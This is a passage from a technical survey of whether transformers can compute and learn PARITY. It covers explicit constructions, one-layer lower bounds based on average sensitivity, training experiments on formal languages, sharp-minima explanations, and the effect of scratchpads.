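The first layer computes ln n in this way. In the second, a head gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a weight of α/n, with α = 1/100. The share of its attention that falls on 1s is

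1/(1 + α/k − α/n).

This share depends on 1/k, and each position i has 1/i in its encoding, so position i can approximate what the share would be if k were i and compare that with the actual share. Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove that the match is always best at position k. The third layer multiplies the quality of the match by a large function of n, so that nearly all attention goes to position k, and retrieves whether k is even.

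They show only that a large enough function exists, since there are finitely many strings of each length, and they give no bound on how fast the encoding must grow. The confidence of their network's output also shrinks on some strings as length increases. The calculation assumes that the string contains at least one 1, and the step that corrects the answer for all-zero strings leaves a score of only 1/(2n) on those strings and −1/(2n) on strings with a single 1.

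*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters. One of them, the layer-norm hash, uses normalization in place of an encoding. It stores a number x by normalizing the vector (x, 1, −x, −1). Multiplying all four entries by the same positive factor doesn't change the result, so a network that has only k/i and 1/i gets the same vector as one that has k and 1.

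*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes the cookbook's PARITY transformer as a two-layer network that works with a causal mask and needs no positional encoding beyond a marker at the start. However, the network uses hard attention and layer normalization with epsilon = 0, and the paper notes that standard gradient methods cannot train networks with these two features.

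Their own construction avoids both. It has four layers, uses softmax attention, and has no layer normalization. Its positional encoding is the same for every input length and grows only polynomially with the position. Only the last position needs to gather information, so the network works with or without a causal mask.

It again finds position k by comparing 1/k with 1/i, but now it has to do so inside an attention score, which multiplies numbers from the last position by numbers from position i. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore use −(1/k − 1/i)², which expands into such products. The scores of nearby positions may differ by as little as n^(−4), so the network has to multiply the scores by about n^10.

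One of the terms to enlarge is a number that the last position has just computed from k. Multiplying it by n^10 would mean multiplying two numbers at the same position, which neither attention nor a feedforward network with ReLU units does directly. An extra layer instead uses a head that averages the numbers i^10 with weights i^γ, where γ is between 5 and 10 and depends on k. The average is close to n^10·(γ+1)/(γ+11), which supplies the required product. In the last layer, position k's score then exceeds every other position's by an amount of order n^6.

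The error estimates hold only if 1s make up a small share of the string, so the first layer splits the string into a fixed, even number of interleaved parts. It adds a 1 to each part so that every part contains at least one. Because the number of parts is even, the added 1s don't change the overall parity. The remaining layers compute the parities of all parts at once, and the final feedforward network combines them, producing a gap that does not shrink as n grows.

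Kozachinskiy and colleagues write that polynomial growth makes it possible to implement the encoding at practical lengths. The numbers are still very large, since i^10 is 10^30 at position 1,000.

| Construction | Layers | Conditions of Lemma 5 dropped | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, no layer normalization | 2 | none, so confidence vanishes | bounded, depends on n |
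| Chiang and Cholak, epsilon = 0 | 3 | Lipschitz continuity | bounded, depends on n |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | bounded encodings | same for every n, no limit on growth |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | soft attention, Lipschitz continuity | none except a start marker |
| Yang, Strobl and colleagues | fixed number | bounded encodings; in one version also standard soft attention | polynomial growth, depends on n |
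| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | bounded encodings | same for every n, polynomial growth |

### Why one layer is not enough

All these networks have at least two layers, and for several years nobody knew whether one was enough. Earlier proofs about one-layer transformers divided the input between two parties and showed that the parties would have to exchange a lot of information. This argument works only if the network computes with limited precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) removes that restriction by using the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can produce. It proves that a small one-layer transformer cannot decide whether a list of integers contains two that add up to zero.

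Neither method works for PARITY. For any split of the bits between two parties, one party only has to tell the other whether its own count of 1s is odd. Unlimited precision also makes a single layer surprisingly powerful. Kozachinskiy showed that one layer can recognize palindromes by storing the differences between mirrored bits as the decimal digits of one number and checking whether that number is zero.

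Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga settled the question with average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that change the answer when flipped. They proved that this average is at most √n times a power of log n for any function a one-layer transformer computes. For PARITY it is n, so no one-layer transformer can compute PARITY at every length.

The proof starts from the formula for attention at the last position, which is the only position whose attention affects the output of a one-layer network. If the last bit is fixed, each term in the head's weighted sum depends on only one bit. Any function of a single bit x can be written as a + bx, so the weighted sum is a linear polynomial in the bits. The sum of the weights, by which it is divided, is also a linear polynomial. Each number a head returns is therefore a ratio of two linear polynomials, however complicated the positional encoding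 is.

The rest of the network has a fixed size. Kozachinskiy and colleagues write its calculation as a formula about real numbers and apply the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which turns any such formula into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. The answer then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, each of a fixed degree.

Flipping a bit can change the answer only by changing one of these signs. Daniel Kane had proved that the sign of a fixed-degree polynomial has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n. Adding a fixed number of these bounds changes only the constant. The bound is nearly the best possible, because one layer can compute MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

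The theorem is about recognition, so it rules out even a one-layer network with a vanishing margin. It holds even with unlimited precision and any positional encoding, including one that depends on n. The model leaves out layer normalization, but the argument should still apply with it. Normalization adds only divisions and a square root, which formulas about real numbers can also express.

### How large a one-layer network would have to be

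A one-layer network can compute PARITY if its size may grow with n. One head computes k/n, and a large enough feedforward network determines whether k is odd. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, measured how large the network must be.

Hsu first replaces the feedforward network with a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p. If the layer has h heads and computes PARITY on n bits, then h·p must be at least n/4. With 12 heads and 10,000 bits, for example, the degree must be at least 209. Making the heads' output vectors longer does not lower this bound.

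Hsu leaves the last bit free, which makes each head a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2. Bringing h heads to a common denominator gives degree at most 2h, and applying the rational function gives at most 2hp. Paturi and Saks proved in 1994 that if the sign of a ratio of polynomials computes PARITY, the degrees of its numerator and denominator add up to at least n. Multiplying the numerator by the denominator gives a polynomial with the same sign as the ratio. Averaging this product over all strings with k ones gives a polynomial in k that must change sign at every step from 0 to n, which takes n roots. Since the numerator and denominator each have degree at most 2hp, 4hp is at least n.

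For ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units, the bound also depends on the margin between acceptance and rejection. If the number of feedforward layers ℓ is fixed and the margin shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, then h·m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n, where m is the number of units per layer. This version assumes limits on the size of the weights and the heads' outputs. Hsu reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 derived and wrote up this part of the paper from a prompt.

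Two layers are therefore the minimum for PARITY in general, since Chiang and Cholak's network has two. But their network needs an encoding that depends on n. Three layers are enough with softmax attention, no layer normalization and an encoding that is the same for every n, provided every position can attend to all others. If the encoding must also grow at most polynomially and the network must work with a causal mask, the best known construction has four layers, and nobody has shown whether two or three would be enough.

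## Learnability: why training rarely finds PARITY

People worked out the parameters of the PARITY networks by hand. Training instead starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on examples. Two years before Chiang and Cholak showed that a solution exists, experiments suggested that training doesn't find one.

### Small transformers and LSTMs on 27 languages

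In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers and LSTMs on 18 regular languages and 9 languages that require unbounded counting. For most languages, the training set had 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. At every position, the network had to predict which symbols could come next and whether the string could end there. A string counted as correct only if all the predictions were right.

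The table gives the percentage of correct strings for some of the languages. The LSTMs scored 100 percent on all of them in both columns.

| Language | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, next longer range |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, causal mask only | 100 | 100 |
| (ab)* | 100 | 100 |
| Dyck-(1,2) | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| (aa)* | 100 | 0 |
| PARITY | 68.7 | 0 |

The strict scoring exaggerates the collapse on longer strings. A network that was right on 95 percent of prefixes, with independent errors, would get only about 2 percent of 75-symbol strings right.

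For (aa)*, the obstacle was the positional encoding. The transformers' score at the training lengths fell to 1.3 percent without residual connections, which carry each position's vector directly to the next layer. This suggests that the transformers had memorized which positions were even. With an encoding that alternates between +1 and −1, networks scored 100 percent in both ranges even without residual connections.

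A three-layer hard-attention network can recognize Dyck-(1,2), so the poor result on this language can't come from a lack of expressive power. Yao and colleagues later had more success with deeper nesting, but they used a different encoding and scored only the closing brackets.

Bhattamishra and colleagues limited their transformers to at most four layers and 17,888 parameters so that they couldn't memorize the training set. Success on longer strings is therefore good evidence that a model learned a general method. Failure is weaker evidence, because a larger network might have succeeded.

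They also trained only on strings that belong to the language. This is less of a handicap for PARITY than it seems, because both 0 and 1 are always allowed next and the network only has to learn whether the string may end, which depends on the parity of the prefix so far. Each training string therefore supplies the correct answer for all of its prefixes, yet the transformers still failed.

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a transformer with only a causal mask cannot compute PARITY. On a string of 1s, every position averages identical vectors, so all positions get the same result. The proof assumes the string has no start marker. A start marker makes the average change from position to position, and the PARITY network in *The Transformer Cookbook* relies on this change.

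### Counting by averaging

Transformers have succeeded on Dyck-1 because a head can average +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, as in the two-layer generator by Yao and colleagues. This average equals the nesting depth divided by the position i. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if the average never becomes negative and is zero at the end, and a feedforward network can check both conditions.

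The same method works for Shuffle-k, which has k types of brackets and requires each type to balance separately. For example, "([)]" belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2. The network computes a separate average for each type.

Transformers can learn this method through training. Bhattamishra and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned Shuffle-2 and found nearly uniform attention weights and a correlation of about 0.99 between the attention outputs and the ratio of depth to length. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, transformers scored 100 percent on Shuffle-2 strings of up to 100 symbols and 93 percent on strings of 101 to 150. With standard absolute encodings, the score on the 101 to 150 range was 63.3 percent, perhaps because training had not included the encodings of the later positions.

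Unique hard attention cannot recognize Dyck-1, so these networks used averaging, which Hahn's first theorem does not cover. His Lemma 5 still applies to them. A single unmatched bracket changes the average at position i by only 1/i, or 0.0067 at position 150, so a nonzero average becomes harder to distinguish from zero as strings grow.

Brackets require only the sign of a count, whereas PARITY requires the network to tell every count from the next one.

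### A solution that a small error destroys

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their exact PARITY solution. The networks never learned the task, and many other training settings didn't help.

To see why, they took their exact solution, with epsilon = 0 in layer normalization, and varied the one weight that computes k/n, the share of 1s. Near the correct value of 1, the cross-entropy rises and falls so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble returning to the solution after even a small change to the weight.

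The swings follow from the construction, in which the network marks position k and checks whether k is odd. With a weight of 1.02, the network marks position 51 for a string with 50 ones and gives the wrong answer. For a string with 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 is enough to cause the same kind of error. Increasing the weight further moves the mark to an even position again, then to an odd one, so the local slope of the error gives little information about where the correct value lies.

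### FIRST and diluted attention

By contrast, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers easily learned FIRST, the language of strings that begin with a 1, but made mistakes on longer strings. They trained transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. Those trained at length 10 were hardly more accurate than guessing.

They explain this with a one-layer network in which position 1 gets e^c times as much attention as any other position, but the other bits also contribute to the score. The network is right on every string only if e^c is greater than n − 1, where n is the number of positions, including the marker in front. Setting e^c to 11 is therefore enough for all strings of 10 bits. On a random string of 1,000 bits, the first bit then contributes 5 units in the right direction, while the others add a random amount with a standard deviation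 of about 16, so the network would be right only about 62 percent of the time.

Training on short strings does not push the network toward a larger c. Measurements fit this account, since networks trained on shorter strings put less attention on the first position of a long test string.

The remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n. The factor e^c becomes n^c, so with c = 1 the first position always gets slightly more than half of the attention. With this change, transformers trained at any of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000, and their cross-entropy fell to zero.

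Scaling also helped English-to-Vietnamese machine translation when Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11.4 to 12.4, a statistically significant gain. When the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6 without and 32.5 with it). Diluted attention therefore seems to account for only a small part of the trouble with long sentences, although the short-sentence training set was also only a third as large.

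Lemma 5 applies equally to FIRST and PARITY, but a simple change to attention made only FIRST learnable at all lengths. An explanation of what training finds has to account for this difference.

### Hahn's second explanation: sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation in 2024 for why training rarely finds PARITY. They argued that Hahn's bound overstates the difficulty of FIRST, and that later results on expressive power make PARITY seem too easy because it has a short program in RASP, a programming language that models transformer computations.

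Their alternative is average sensitivity, which is n for PARITY, about √n for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST. A network can respond strongly to single bits in two ways: it can have large parameters, or it can use layer normalization to enlarge small differences. Normalization enlarges differences most when the vector's entries are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin take the largest such factor at any position in a layer, add 1, and multiply the results over all layers. They call the product the blowup and prove that

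C · (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of heads per layer. C depends on the size of the parameters and positional encodings and grows exponentially with the attention parameters above the first layer.

For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000, so either the parameters or the blowup must grow with length. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the term stays below 1. The exponential part of C doesn't include the first layer's attention parameters, which fits the fact that log n scaling makes FIRST easy. The same scaling in the first layer doesn't help with PARITY.

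A large blowup is fragile because it requires a vector whose entries are almost equal, and a random change to the parameters usually destroys this. By Theorem 6, if a wide network computes PARITY with outputs of exactly +1 and −1 at every length, then after a tiny random shift of all its parameters, its mean squared error on long strings is at least about 1. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1, so the shift makes the network useless. The solution is therefore a sharp minimum, where the error is zero but rises steeply in almost every direction.

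This would explain why randomly initialized transformers have low sensitivity and why a network that has almost learned PARITY still fails on longer strings. It also means the fragile weight in Chiang and Cholak's construction is not a flaw in their design.

In the theorem, the string length goes to infinity before the shift shrinks, so at any fixed length, a small enough shift may do no harm. Because Hahn and Rofin compute sensitivity from squared differences in the output, the theorem doesn't cover networks whose outputs for odd and even strings move closer together as n grows. It also doesn't cover positional encodings that grow without limit, like those in the constructions by Kozachinskiy and his co-authors.

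### What happens at lengths 4 to 30

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training separate transformers for each string length from 4 to 30, with 10 random starting points per function and length. They then added small random numbers to the parameters and measured how much the outputs changed. For PARITY, this sharpness rose steadily with length. For FIRST, MAJORITY and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

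Some networks did learn PARITY. In 39 successful runs at length 25, the error stayed high and then dropped suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same time. Training can therefore find these sharp minima at a fixed, short length. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so their sharpness measurements don't show how often training succeeds.

Another experiment tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of 10 bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used its predictions as the answers for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original random ones. New transformers trained on all 1,024 answers also reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the original ones.

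The paper lists several limits of its theorems, which concern very long inputs, networks without a causal mask, and tasks with a single output. The theorems describe the shape of the error surface, not the path training takes across it. A sharp minimum could plausibly make training miss a solution, but the theorems don't prove that it will.

### What "unlearnable" means in a 2026 result

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), including Hahn, went further in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* and called both PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable" on long enough inputs. The claim about FIRST is surprising, since every network they trained on it at length 100 learned it perfectly.

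"Unlearnable" here means that almost every randomly chosen parameter setting fails on long enough strings. A setting fails at a given length if any of its outputs isn't on the correct side of zero by at least a fixed margin. The proof counts strings of sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, while MAJORITY has exponentially many.

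They prove that, with epsilon = 0, a random transformer almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the number of entries in each vector and L is the number of layers. Transformers with almost every parameter setting therefore cannot compute a function that has fewer such strings.

The guarantee applies only for sufficiently large N. For D = 512 and L = 6, the formula gives about N^37.6, which exceeds the number of N-bit strings until N is about 311. The guarantee therefore cannot hold at shorter lengths for a network of this size, and it may not hold until N is much larger.

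The theorem also applies to randomly chosen parameters, whereas training searches for good ones. If a network classifies all strings of one length correctly by a clear margin, small enough changes to its parameters normally leave its answers unchanged, so the settings that work at that length occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space. The theorem implies that this volume shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer. Kövér and colleagues cite work linking the volume of working settings to how well trained networks generalize, but they don't prove that training fails.

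With a positive epsilon, as in practice, they conclude more broadly that no fixed transformer in their model can recognize a function with a fixed margin at all lengths unless, beyond some length, the function gives the same answer for all strings of the same length. This follows from the same O(1/n) influence as in Hahn's Lemma 5, and it rules out both MAJORITY and FIRST. Their model also leaves out the log n scaling with which Chiang and Cholak's networks learned FIRST from short strings.

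The result fits the failure of unscaled transformers on longer FIRST strings. But it groups FIRST with PARITY, which Kövér and colleagues' networks failed to learn at length 100. At practical lengths, average sensitivity distinguishes FIRST from PARITY better than this definition of unlearnability does.

### Why written steps help

When a transformer writes the parity of each prefix on a scratchpad, each step depends on only two symbols, so its sensitivity stays bounded however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with a scratchpad even at lengths around 300.

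The model needs to read its earlier answers. Bhattamishra's transformers also received the parity of every prefix as a training target, but they had to compute each one from the original bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived upper bounds on the error that remains after training on a limited number of examples. They considered an idealized learner that fits the training data while keeping its parameters and sharpness small. They built a network for the task by hand, bounded its size and sharpness, and assumed the learner finds a solution at least as good on both measures. In their experiments on simpler functions, trained networks were better by a factor of roughly 100.

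For PARITY on T bits, the bound without written steps grows at least exponentially with T. Lintilhac and Shaikh describe the growth with written steps as linear, because errors can enter at each of T steps. But the exponent in that bound also contains terms that depend on T, so the growth is linear only if those terms are held fixed.

Both results are upper bounds, so the exponential one doesn't prove that PARITY is hard to learn in a single pass. The experiments give more direct evidence of difficulty. With 20-bit inputs and 8,192 training examples, the most complex functions the small transformers learned were sums of five-bit parities, which took many times longer to learn than simpler functions.

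*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a one-layer transformer learns k-PARITY, the parity of k unknown positions in a longer string, during training. The transformer combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, so eight bits take three rounds.

They prove that the transformer can learn this if it gets feedback on intermediate results. With reinforcement learning that rewards each round, it learns the whole chain in one parameter update. With supervised training in which the network continues from its own earlier output, it learns one round per update. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the update contains almost no information about which bits matter.

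In their proof, Lyu and colleagues fix the feedforward function that combines two bits and use a mask that lets each round read only the previous one. Training therefore only has to find which positions to pair.
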